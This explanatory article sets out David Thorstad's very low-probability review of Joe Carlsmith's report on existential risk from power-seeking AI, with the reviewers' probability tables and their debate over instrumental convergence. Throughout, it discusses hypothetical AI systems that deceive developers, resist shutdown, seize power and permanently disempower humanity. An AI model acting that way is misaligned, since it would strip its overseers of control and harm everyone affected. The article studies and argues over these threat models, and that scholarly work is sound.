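# David Thorstad's review of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

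## Carlsmith's argument and how it was reviewed

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a senior research analyst at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, released a draft report on whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that destroys humanity or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) examines a scenario in which people build very capable AI systems with flawed objectives, the systems seek power to pursue them, and humanity permanently loses control of its future. Carlsmith split this scenario into six premises, gave each a probability, and estimated about a 5% chance that such a catastrophe would happen by 2070.

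Open Philanthropy asked several people to review the draft, including David Thorstad, a philosopher who later developed his doubts in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. Thorstad put the chance at 0.00002%.

### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, which he calls APS systems. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. Agentic planning is making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness requires that this model represent the effects of gaining and keeping power with reasonable accuracy.

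A system can plan without being strategically aware. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans its moves but models only the board. Carlsmith's rough test of strategic awareness is whether a system could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, and whether it would use that knowledge in its plans. He did not think the AI systems of 2021 combined planning with strategic awareness. He also deliberately set the required level of capability below "superintelligence", because a system that excels only at hacking or at biology could already be dangerous.

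The premises all concern the period up to 2070:

1. Timelines: it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-impact failures: some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and together do more than $1 trillion of damage.
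5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until nearly all of humanity is permanently without power.
6. Catastrophe: this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Each premise is conditional on the ones before it. The probability of the whole story is therefore a product:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1–2) × … × P(6, given 1–5)

The conditions change what a reader has to estimate. To estimate Disempowerment, for example, a reader has to assume that misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, then judge how likely things are to get worse. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) restates the argument without the conditions and renames Timelines "Possibility" and High-impact failures "Power-Seeking".

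Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when it is unintended and arises from problems with a system's objectives. A trading system that loses money by misjudging a share price is not misaligned, because it was trying to do what its designers wanted. Not all misaligned behaviour threatens humanity. Carlsmith gives the example of a system running an electrical grid that, in certain storms, sends power only to town A when its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. This could do serious harm, but the system is not trying to gain anything or to keep anyone from correcting it. He thinks the existential danger comes mainly from systems that try to do these things.

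### Where deployment comes in

Alignment difficulty compares the task of building an aligned system with that of building a misaligned one that people would still want to use. Carlsmith observes that if developers cannot stop house-cleaning robots from killing cats, few such robots will probably be profitable, and few cats will die. He worries about systems that are useful and appear to behave well enough in testing that someone would be tempted to release them.

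The comparison in Alignment difficulty concerns practical alignment, in which a system does not seek power in unintended ways on the inputs it will actually receive. Carlsmith distinguishes this from full alignment, in which it would not do so on any physically possible input. He expects full alignment to be very difficult. Practical alignment is harder to judge, because developers can also limit what a system is able to do or control the situations it meets.

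Carlsmith devotes a section of the report to why anyone would release a system that will seek power. Developers may be wrong about how a system will behave outside the laboratory, or the system may have deceived them. They may also fear that a competitor will release something first. As more actors become able to build APS systems, it becomes more likely that at least one of them is reckless or overconfident. He compares such systems to genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans and can design vaccines and win elections in return for food and entertainment. In his example, people facing a pandemic would use the chimpanzees even if they knew the animals might someday seize power.

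The fourth of the six premises, High-impact failures, covers both the decision to deploy misaligned systems and what those systems then do. Its damage threshold, in 2021 dollars, is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but well below one estimate of what Covid-19 cost the United States alone ($16 trillion). The fourth premise therefore requires a disaster large enough that governments would notice it, and the fifth requires that they fail to contain it.

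Ben Garfinkel (2021), in his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, found the fifth premise unclear and asked which outcomes count as the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He suggested extinction and a purely AI-run government that ignores or persecutes people. Carlsmith replied that these were close to what he had in mind, and added cases in which AI systems leave humans unharmed but without the resources to pursue their ends. He also argued that no single system has to take over, since chimpanzees are powerless relative to humans as a whole even though no individual human rules the world.

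### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence supports both Alignment difficulty and High-impact failures. It is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as power. Thorstad quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, in which many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because attaining them would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations.

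The thesis is linked more directly to High-impact failures than to Alignment difficulty. If power helps with most goals, then a deployed system with the wrong goals will probably have a reason to seek power, whatever those goals are. The reasoning for Alignment difficulty starts from the goals that developers might choose. They need objectives that make a system useful and that power would not serve, and if the thesis holds, such objectives are hard to find. A small mistake in specifying an objective then matters much more.

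Carlsmith gives the thesis a narrower form, fitted to APS systems. He argues that if a system is not fully aligned, and some of its misaligned behaviour involves strategically aware planning towards problematic objectives, then "in general and by default" we should expect it to also seek power in unintended ways on some inputs. His main reason is that power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition, and a strategically aware planner can recognise this and act on it. One can think of power as the number of options open to an agent, since an agent with more options is more likely to have one that leads to an outcome it prefers. Following Bostrom, he lists five things that tend to help an agent achieve its objectives: self-preservation, protecting its current objectives from change, improving its own cognition, developing technology, and acquiring resources.

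Carlsmith offers one experiment, in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an environment with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders received reward only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders still learned to lock blocks in place as barricades, and then to take control of the ramps before the seekers could use them to get over the barricades. Carlsmith takes this as a rudimentary case of agents discovering that resources are useful. He concedes that the setting was very simple and that it is unclear how much the agents planned. The experimenters were also not trying to discourage the behaviour, as developers of an APS system presumably would be.

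Carlsmith treats the thesis as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Training might teach a system never to consider plans that involve seizing power, even if the system stays misaligned in other ways. He thinks this is possible but delicate, because such a system would understand how power could advance its objectives and would have to keep disregarding that fact whenever it made a plan.

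Some critics object that most people do not seem especially eager for power. Carlsmith replies that people's circumstances explain much of this, since they have roughly equal abilities, face laws and social pressure, and hold ethical commitments. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, even though few devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company. Other critics trace human ambition to an evolutionary history that AI systems will not share. Carlsmith replies that his argument rests on the usefulness of power, not on human nature, but he grants that developers might prevent power-seeking by actively selecting against it, which evolution did not do.

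Carlsmith says instrumental convergence is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. Garfinkel thought the discussion of it was the least convincing part of a report he otherwise found reasonable and balanced. Thorstad, another reviewer, also doubted this part of the argument, though his probability estimates were far lower than Garfinkel's.

### Carlsmith's probabilities

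| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures, for Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment, lower the total the most. On Alignment difficulty, Carlsmith thought that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking in training might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would expose many problems before release. On Disempowerment, he saw a very large gap between a trillion dollars of damage and the end of human control, with room for the world to respond. He was unsure about Incentives because collections of specialised systems might make APS systems unnecessary. On High-impact failures, he expected earlier, smaller incidents to serve as warnings,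 but he was pessimistic about international coordination and thought the less responsible actors would press ahead. He admitted that he had thought little about Catastrophe.

He asked readers to treat all of these numbers as tentative. With low-end and high-end guesses instead of his central ones, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In replies to readers of his forum announcement, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), he put the bottom of that range at 0.1%. He also thought the true figure was a percentage point or two higher than the product, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the six premises were false.

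Carlsmith also knew of the objection, which critics call the multi-stage fallacy, that his method pushes estimates down. People may not fully assume the earlier premises when judging later ones, and they may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each added step lowers the total. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, but noted that a single overall guess can hide how many things have to go wrong.

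In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note on the change includes no new figures for the individual premises.

### The review

Open Philanthropy approached some reviewers because it expected them to disagree with the report, in one direction or the other, and to have worked out why. Others were thoughtful readers from different backgrounds, and a few volunteered after a note to the Global Priorities Institute. Open Philanthropy did not prioritize machine-learning researchers. A group chosen this way can raise good objections, but its average view is little evidence of what experts in general believed.

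The reviewers filled in a common form, with sections on the report as a whole and on its individual steps. Leopold Aschenbrenner's copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021) preserves the instructions. Open Philanthropy admitted that the claims were imprecise, but asked for "rough subjective probabilities" because it considered even a rough number better than a word like "plausible". A footnote explains these probabilities through bets: someone who thinks an event is less than 10% likely would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on a particular face than win $10,000 if the event happens. This definition is clear enough for one person's answers, but two reviewers could still give different numbers only because they read a loosely worded premise differently. Reviewers could also give an overall probability that differed from the product of their answers.

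Carlsmith added replies in blue to the review documents and published them with the reviews. Aschenbrenner argued that rival AI systems and human institutions would keep a misaligned system in check, much as states and companies restrain one another today. Carlsmith answered that competition among AI systems would not help people who could no longer compete with any of them. Nate Soares published his review separately as *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'* (2021), also with Carlsmith's replies inline.

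Carlsmith posted the collection, *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), on 16 December 2021. Aschenbrenner's form is from 10 August that year. Carlsmith's notes on later edits list three additions: a review by Eli Lifland in October 2022, one by Ben Levinstein in July 2023, and a set of reviews by 21 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting) in October 2023. Thorstad's review is not among them, so it dates from 2021. The version of the report on the preprint server arXiv dates only from June 2022. Thorstad was therefore responding to the draft in which Carlsmith's estimate was about 5%, before he raised it to more than 10%.

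## How the estimate of 0.00002% arises

Carlsmith published the reviews with a table of the reviewers' answers. Thorstad's overall estimate matches the product of his six answers, so readers can check the arithmetic and compare each answer with Carlsmith's.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Carlsmith ÷ Thorstad | Thorstad's running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 75% | 0.87 | 75% |
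| Incentives | 80% | 20% | 4 | 15% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1% | 400 | 0.015% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 2.2 | 0.0045% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% | 80 | 0.0000225% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 0.97 | 0.000022% |
| All six | 5.1% | 0.000022% | 233,000 | |

Thorstad's overall estimate is about 2.2 in 10 million, or 1 in 4.5 million, and Carlsmith's is about 233,000 times higher. Most of the gap comes from two premises, Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment, which together contribute a factor of 32,000, while the other four contribute a factor of about 7. Thorstad wanted a stronger positive argument for instrumental convergence, and he doubted that humanity would lose power permanently. He was slightly more confident than Carlsmith on Timelines and Catastrophe. He thought APS systems would probably be feasible by 2070 and agreed that permanent disempowerment would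 be an existential catastrophe.

If Thorstad had given Carlsmith's 40% for Alignment difficulty and kept his other answers, his total would have been about 0.009%. If he had also given 40% for Disempowerment and kept his answers to the other four premises, it would have been about 0.7%, close to the totals of other sceptical reviewers such as Garfinkel (0.4%) and Aschenbrenner (0.5%).

The total also depends heavily on which numbers Thorstad chose to express his doubts. People can't easily tell by introspection whether a claim seems 0.1% or 1% likely. If he had written 1% for Alignment difficulty and 5% for Disempowerment, he would still have expressed strong doubt about both, but his total would have been 100 times higher, at about 0.002%.

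### The other reviewers

The reviewers also included the philosophers Christian Tarsney and David Wallace, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the machine-learning researcher Neel Nanda. Two others, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist, stayed anonymous. The table below is ordered from the lowest overall estimate to the highest. Its last two rows give Carlsmith's answers and the superforecasters' medians from 2023.

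| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Computer scientist | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
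| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | >77% |
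| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

The highest estimate is about 3.5 million times the lowest. The median of the twelve reviewers' estimates is between 2% and 3.5%, not far from Carlsmith's figure. Thorstad differs most from the other reviewers on Alignment difficulty, where the next lowest answer, Garfinkel's, is 150 times higher. The computer scientist, the only other reviewer whose overall estimate was below 0.4%, gave a similar answer to Thorstad's on Disempowerment. Carlsmith notes in his table that the computer scientist may have misread Catastrophe.

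Reviewers could reach the same total for very different reasons. Wallace and the software engineer both arrived at 2%. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070, but that a high-impact failure was almost certain if they were built and the next two premises held. The engineer expected the systems to arrive but thought warnings and feedback would prevent most such failures.

The reviewers answered after reading a report that contained Carlsmith's numbers, so some of their agreement with him may be anchoring. Aschenbrenner gave the same answers as Carlsmith on three premises. But Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reported in the *Alignment Newsletter* that he had estimated the six premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%. This is only one case, but it shows that a reader could reach a similar figure without copying it.

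High-end estimates have since entered public debate. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described the alarm after millions of people learned that leading AI researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher.

### The superforecasters

The forecasting company Good Judgment collected the superforecasters' answers. The forecasters first worked alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, where others joined in. They gave their final numbers in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) reports their median estimates. The forecasters were more confident than Carlsmith in the first three premises and much less confident in the last three.

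Their answers support only part of Thorstad's position. Like him, they thought Disempowerment very unlikely, though their 5% is ten times his figure. But their median for Alignment difficulty was 58%, which is higher than Carlsmith's answer and 580 times Thorstad's. Thorstad's answer on Alignment difficulty lowers his total more than any of his others, and the group did not share his doubt even though their overall estimate was well below Carlsmith's.

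The forecasters' answers also depended heavily on how Good Judgment put the question. Their overall median was 1%, but multiplying their medians for the separate premises gives about 0.2%. Part of this gap may be a statistical artefact, because the product of several medians need not equal the median of the individual products. They gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI (artificial general intelligence) by 2200, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. They also gave AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, half of what they gave APS systems. Carlsmith notes that the two terms are defined differently, but he was not sure that this could justify so large a gap. One forecaster gave two sets of answers because "strategic awareness" could mean two things, and Carlsmith averaged the two sets.

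Carlsmith lowered his estimate slightly in response. He was not persuaded by most of the forecasters' written arguments, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions that reach decades ahead. He also regarded Catastrophe, for which their median was 40%, as largely an ethical question on which he had less reason to defer to them. But he reasoned that since higher forecasts would have made him more confident, lower ones had to make him at least a little less confident.

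Asking for six separate probabilities helps show where people disagree. Without them, a reader would know only that Thorstad thought the risk was tiny, and would probably guess that he doubted powerful AI was coming. The method cannot show which estimate is right, because forecasters earn trust by making many predictions that later prove true or false, and nobody has a record of predicting existential catastrophes.

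### The multi-stage fallacy

Soares quantifies the multi-stage objection to Carlsmith's method. If people assign each step a probability near 50% to look reasonably uncertain, an argument with *n* steps gets a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever its subject. Six steps give about 1.6%, and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps. He found a mild form of the effect in his own estimates, getting 77% with three premises and 69% when he quickly answered all six.

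Soares also argues that the later steps in a story often deserve very high probabilities. If the first few surprising steps have come true, some common cause is probably at work, and it will tend to make the remaining steps come true too. Soares thinks the statistician Nate Silver overlooked this when he forecast Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination in stages. In his replies, Carlsmith describes what such a common cause might be. If Trump was simply a very effective campaigner, that would help him through every stage.

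In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith accepts that such links between premises matter. He was already considering a higher figure for Disempowerment, because the causes of a trillion-dollar disaster might also make a complete loss of control more likely. But he maintains that some claims do require several separate things to happen. His example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Multiplication is the right way to estimate the probability of that prediction. He thinks the argument about AI has at least two or three separate parts, since AI has to arrive, alignment has to be hard, and people have to fail at it.

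Some reviewers' answers give a rough idea of how large the effect might be. Garfinkel was surprised that his came to only 0.4%. He would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent, about five times as much, and he acknowledged that the number of steps might have biased him downwards. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to about 44%, but he gave 65% overall, partly because of the multi-stage fallacy. These differences are far smaller than a factor of 233,000. If Thorstad had answered 50% to all six questions, his total would have been about 70,000 times higher.

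The objection is stronger against Thorstad's answer on Disempowerment alone, which is 0.5%. That answer is conditional on Alignment difficulty, to which he gave only 1 chance in 1,000, and on High-impact failures. Someone who had been wrong about both would have good reason to doubt their other views too, and 0.5% leaves little room for that doubt, though he may have already allowed for it. Raising this answer could not bring his estimate near Carlsmith's, because his first three answers limit the total to 0.015% even if everything after them is certain.

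A critic therefore has to dispute the 0.1%. One commenter on Carlsmith's collection of reviews suggested that people should perhaps hesitate more over very low probabilities than over very high ones, because giving a premise 100% should be no more controversial than leaving it out of the argument.

### The reaction online

Carlsmith also posted the reviews on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. One commenter "guffawed" at Thorstad's figure, thought some of the other reviewers' numbers were not much better, and told people to calibrate themselves, linking to an Open Philanthropy training exercise. Another replied that very high and very low credences are not wrong in principle, since anyone who spreads their belief over millions of distinct possibilities must give some of them extremely low probabilities, or the total will exceed 1. But this commenter also called some of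 the reviewers' numbers "pretty ridiculous".

People are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. An exercise can check this with a set of quick questions, but checking answers of 0.1% would take thousands of comparable answers, so the advice to calibrate could not have settled whether Thorstad was right. The reply is also a weak defence of him. It explains why a particular lottery ticket deserves a tiny probability, but Alignment difficulty is a broad claim about which of two engineering tasks is harder, and every other reviewer who gave a probability for it put it at 15% or more.

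Thorstad mentioned the episode in December 2022, while discussing his new blog with readers on the Effective Altruism Forum. He recalled that his review had not been well received online and quoted the comment, which he said had been LessWrong's top comment for a while. He still did not think the risk was very high and planned to explain why, but he did not defend the exact figure.

### Allowing for error in one's own reasoning

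Thorstad might also have made a mistake that he could not see. Anyone who reaches a probability as low as 1 in 4.5 million has to ask how likely it is that their reasoning contains an error, because that chance can easily be larger than the probability itself. The following calculation is only an illustration, and comes from neither Thorstad nor Carlsmith. Suppose someone is 95% confident in Thorstad's estimate but gives Carlsmith's a weight of 1 in 20:

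0.05 × 5.1% + 0.95 × 0.000022% ≈ 0.26%

The result is more than 11,000 times Thorstad's figure, and almost all of it comes from Carlsmith's estimate, which this person thinks is probably wrong. Giving that estimate a weight of 1 in 1,000 would still produce an average of about 0.005%. The average would be no more than double Thorstad's figure only if the weight were about 1 in 233,000 or less.

The obvious reply is that the calculation assumes what it needs to show, that Carlsmith's estimate deserves a weight of 1 in 20. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), Thorstad makes a similar complaint about longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. He objects when they answer criticism by giving a disputed claim a "nontrivial" probability without offering new evidence for it. He points out that anyone can invent high-stakes claims,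 such as that a dictator named Carol will torture all living beings for a very long time. Most strong claims about the distant future must get very low probabilities, because each is incompatible with countless others. He concludes that giving such a claim a higher probability requires an argument.

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the people Thorstad criticised, replied in the comments that his numbers only illustrated how expected value works. He also thought the invented dystopias were far less credible than the claim he had been discussing, that humanity faces high risk now but will be much safer if it survives.

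Their exchange was about longtermism, but both points apply here. The weight of 1 in 20 is arbitrary, and such averaging favours the highest estimate. The same weight on Soares's 77% would give almost 4%. Thorstad may also have allowed for possible errors when he chose 0.1%, in which case the average would count them twice. But Carlsmith supported his estimate with a long argument, whereas the dictator Carol was simply invented, and ten of the twelve reviewers put the risk at 0.4% or more. Their agreement is weak evidence because of how Open Philanthropy chose them, but it does not have to be strong to justify more weight than 1 in 233,000. Even a reader who finds Thorstad's objections convincing would therefore have trouble defending 0.00002% as a final estimate.

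In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates argues that the spread of possible risks matters at least as much as the central estimate, because a model with many steps allows for far more low-risk worlds than high-risk ones. For example, if a model has two independent steps, each equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%, the combined risk is 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, with equal chances. The average is 25%, but the risk is below 10% in three of the four cases. Similarly, someone whose average estimate is 0.26% can still believe that the risk is almost certainly negligible.

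Thorstad does not appear to have published another figure for the risk. On the podcast *Into AI Safety* in October 2025, he said, without giving a number, that existential risk was "a lot lower than people think it is", and he named AI first among the risks he thought longtermists had exaggerated most. In his 2026 paper, he argues that the leading arguments do not establish the strong form of instrumental convergence on which the case for power-seeking depends. This claim is more modest than his 2021 estimate, because a conclusion can be far more likely than 1 in 4.5 million even if the arguments for it do not establish it.

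## Thorstad's objections and Carlsmith's responses

According to the summary Carlsmith published with the reviews, Thorstad doubted instrumental convergence and permanent disempowerment, and wanted more clarity about agentic planning and how much strategic awareness a system must have. Thorstad has since developed his objection to instrumental convergence at length, and Carlsmith now grants part of it.

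### Planning, strategic awareness and disempowerment

Other reviewers also had trouble with the definitions. Lifland wanted Carlsmith to explain more clearly what strategic awareness is, Garfinkel asked what role planning plays in the argument, and the anonymous computer scientist hesitated over the definition of APS systems. "Planning" is hard to define even for a program that plays Go. AlphaGo searches through possible continuations before it moves. A version trained well enough to pick good moves without searching might still play as well as a person, and it is unclear whether that would count as planning.

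The definition of an APS system affects the probabilities. If almost any system that can finish a long task counts, companies clearly have strong incentives to build one. If the system must also understand politics, computer security and its own place in the world, narrower systems might do most of the useful work, which makes the Incentives premise less likely.

Carlsmith's replies to Garfinkel deal with similar questions. Garfinkel proposed a simpler definition, in which an APS system is one that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it great and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith objected that this would include systems that produce plans but do not use them to pursue any objective. He also wanted to include systems that would have been powerful in 2021, even if the world's defences are so much better when they arrive that they gain little power. But he liked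 Garfinkel's description of the developers' task, which is that they may have to create systems that could work out how to seize power but choose not to.

Garfinkel also questioned whether an APS system would be a single agent. He noted that thousands of people with different skills developed the International Space Station, using many pieces of software, and that AI might do such work through a similar network of specialised parts. Knowledge of how institutions go wrong might then be more useful than analogies with human psychology. Carlsmith agreed that his abstractions could mislead here. He wrote that Google is an agent in some sense, but that anyone who predicted its behaviour as if it were a very big person would often be wrong. He thought developers might face both difficulties, because much of the important work could still happen inside parts that nobody fully understands.

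Carlsmith gives a more exact account of planning in a later essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025). He separates the ability to plan from behaviour that planning drives, since a language model might be able to make plans without using them to produce its text. A dangerous system must also stick to its plan, consider plans that involve seizing power, and care about outcomes far enough ahead for the power to be of use. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from extra computing power, but may not have time to hack into anything. The essay answers much of the complaint about clarity, though Carlsmith does not present it as an answer to Thorstad.

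Thorstad's doubt about permanent disempowerment also depends partly on what counts as disempowerment. Garfinkel asked whether the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which emulations of human brains run the economy, would count. Carlsmith replied that it depends on whether the emulations are human and on how far people intended the change. He considered it a borderline case if people gave up control through a series of trades they all agreed to, but most would not have wanted the result on reflection. Counting such cases would make Disempowerment more likely but Catastrophe less certain. Thorstad's probabilities for these two premises, 0.5% and 98%, fit a strict reading that counts only the worst outcomes.

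In his 2026 paper, Thorstad says critics could distinguish several kinds of disempowerment and question whether the most troubling will happen, but he leaves that argument to others. He also cites his own work among the technical challenges to the first premise, to which he had assigned a probability of 75% in 2021. The paper focuses on instrumental convergence.

### Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit

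Thorstad returned to Carlsmith's report in 2023 on his blog, Reflective Altruism. He discussed it in Parts 6 to 8 of *Exaggerating the risks*, a series about estimates of existential risk that he considers too high. He had begun the series with climate change because he thought it was among the easiest risks to study empirically.

Thorstad's central argument separates two claims that writers on instrumental convergence often conflate. The first is that power would help almost any agent achieve its goals. Thorstad regards this as nearly trivial for a sophisticated agent, since it is true even of toddlers and toads. The second is that AI systems that understand the usefulness of power will seek enough of it to disempower everyone. The first claim does not establish the second, because a toad that would benefit from taking power away from humanity is not therefore disposed to try. Thorstad said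 it would be disappointing if Carlsmith argued mainly for the first claim, and concluded that he did. Carlsmith needed to support the second, but Thorstad wrote that "we have literally not seen an argument for this claim".

The paper restates the distinction and adds a third claim. Thorstad defines them roughly as follows:

- Goal Realization: there are several things, such as power, that would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
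- Goal Pursuit: there are several things that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: there are several things that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power in an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom's formulation asserts Goal Realization and then infers Goal Pursuit from it. Thorstad objects that the first claim is about goals and the second is about agents, which usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. He says that money would serve many of his own goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

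The step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns how much power an agent wants. Thorstad notes that most people, himself included, hope to be paid every month, but far fewer would rob a bank, and almost nobody tries to gain permanent control of humanity. He thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most of them find ruling the world unappealing. He also mentions, but does not pursue, a doubt about whether AI systems will have goals that they try to maximise.

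The bank example shows that Goal Pursuit does not follow from Goal Realization. AI systems might still rob banks, since a badly misaligned system might lack the values that lead Thorstad to refuse. The example does not establish how misaligned AI systems are likely to be, a question Thorstad takes up later in the paper.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which Thorstad applies to "a wide range of intelligent agents," may also be stronger than Carlsmith's argument requires. High-impact failures requires only that some deployed systems seek power, and Disempowerment concerns their combined effect. If developers release thousands of systems, a small minority behaving badly could be enough, and many systems that each seek moderate power could together leave people with very little.

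Thorstad states the six premises unconditionally, which makes this difference larger. In that form, the argument includes the claims that misaligned systems will seek power and that humanity will be disempowered. Carlsmith makes neither claim and thinks both are unlikely. An argument can give someone good reason to put the chance of disempowerment at 5% without establishing that it will happen.

### What Carlsmith argued in 2021

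Thorstad's charge that Carlsmith argued only for Goal Realization is partly right. In the report's abstract, Carlsmith writes that agents with problematic objectives would "plausibly have instrumental incentives to seek power over humans". An agent can have an incentive and never act on it. But in his full statement of instrumental convergence, Carlsmith predicts that such systems will seek power on some inputs. This is a form of Goal Pursuit, though he supports it mainly on the grounds that power is useful.

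Carlsmith claims only that a system would seek power "on some inputs," which can be true of a system that never does harm. For example, a system might seize power only if someone handed it control of every army, and nobody ever does. To predict a disaster, he has to show that systems will seek power in the situations they actually encounter, which is the problem he calls practical alignment.

Later in the report, Carlsmith addresses this problem by discussing how developers could limit what a system can do, or arrange its incentives so that it does not benefit from seeking power. He compares this to hiring a selfish contractor, Bob, who wants money. The employer pays Bob for his work, keeps him away from the company's bank account, and relies on the law to deter theft. Bob's selfishness then need not be a problem, although the arrangement might fail if he were much better at hacking or avoiding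 detection. Carlsmith also notes that weaker systems have more reason to cooperate with people, and that systems with short time horizons have less to gain from deception.

The report therefore does consider whether power-seeking would be worthwhile for an AI system. Carlsmith pointed this out in 2024, when a commenter claimed that he had ignored the question and listed Thorstad among those who had noticed it first. The commenter retracted the claim and apologised. But Carlsmith accepted that the discussion of instrumental convergence was among the weakest parts of the report. He described the section on practical alignment as more a catalogue of challenges than a direct argument that systems will seek power, and said he should have explained how the section related to the weaker claim before it.

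In the same reply, Carlsmith mentioned an earlier response to Thorstad. He still thought it reasonable to expect power-seeking on some inputs. He said that drawing a conclusion about the inputs systems will actually receive requires judging how hard it is to control their objectives, capabilities and circumstances together. This concedes Thorstad's logical point that the usefulness of power does not settle what a system will do, but not that the risk is tiny.

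### Carlsmith's cost-benefit account

The reply appeared under *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith 2024), a post that gives a fuller account of when an AI system would try to take over. In it, Carlsmith observes that general arguments for AI risk rarely examine an AI's motives in detail, or the trade-offs facing a system that is not yet all-powerful, and he calls his own report "somewhat guilty" of this. In the 2025 essay, he says he left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work. He does not present either text as a reply to Thorstad, though after the commenter's complaint he added citations to people who had raised similar objections.

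The account compares an AI system's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. In the essay, Carlsmith describes an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would have to leave her old life and live under a false identity. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how much she minds lying and stealing, how much she fears being caught, and how happy she is in her job.

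Carlsmith presents the comparison in a diagram. One simple way to write it is that seizing power is the better choice if

p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

Here *p* is the chance of success. Carlsmith's other terms are ambition (*A*), the value of having the power; inhibition (*I*), the agent's aversion to what it would have to do to get it; failure aversion (*F*), its aversion to a failed attempt; and satisfaction (*S*), the value of its best alternative.

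Suppose, for example, that *A* is 100, *I* is 30, *F* is 60 and *S* is 20. With a 50% chance of success, the left side is 5, so the employee stays in her job. If her chance of success rises to 99%, the left side is almost 69 and she steals the money. But if her aversion to stealing is 90 instead of 30, the left side is only about 9 even with a 99% chance of success, so she stays.

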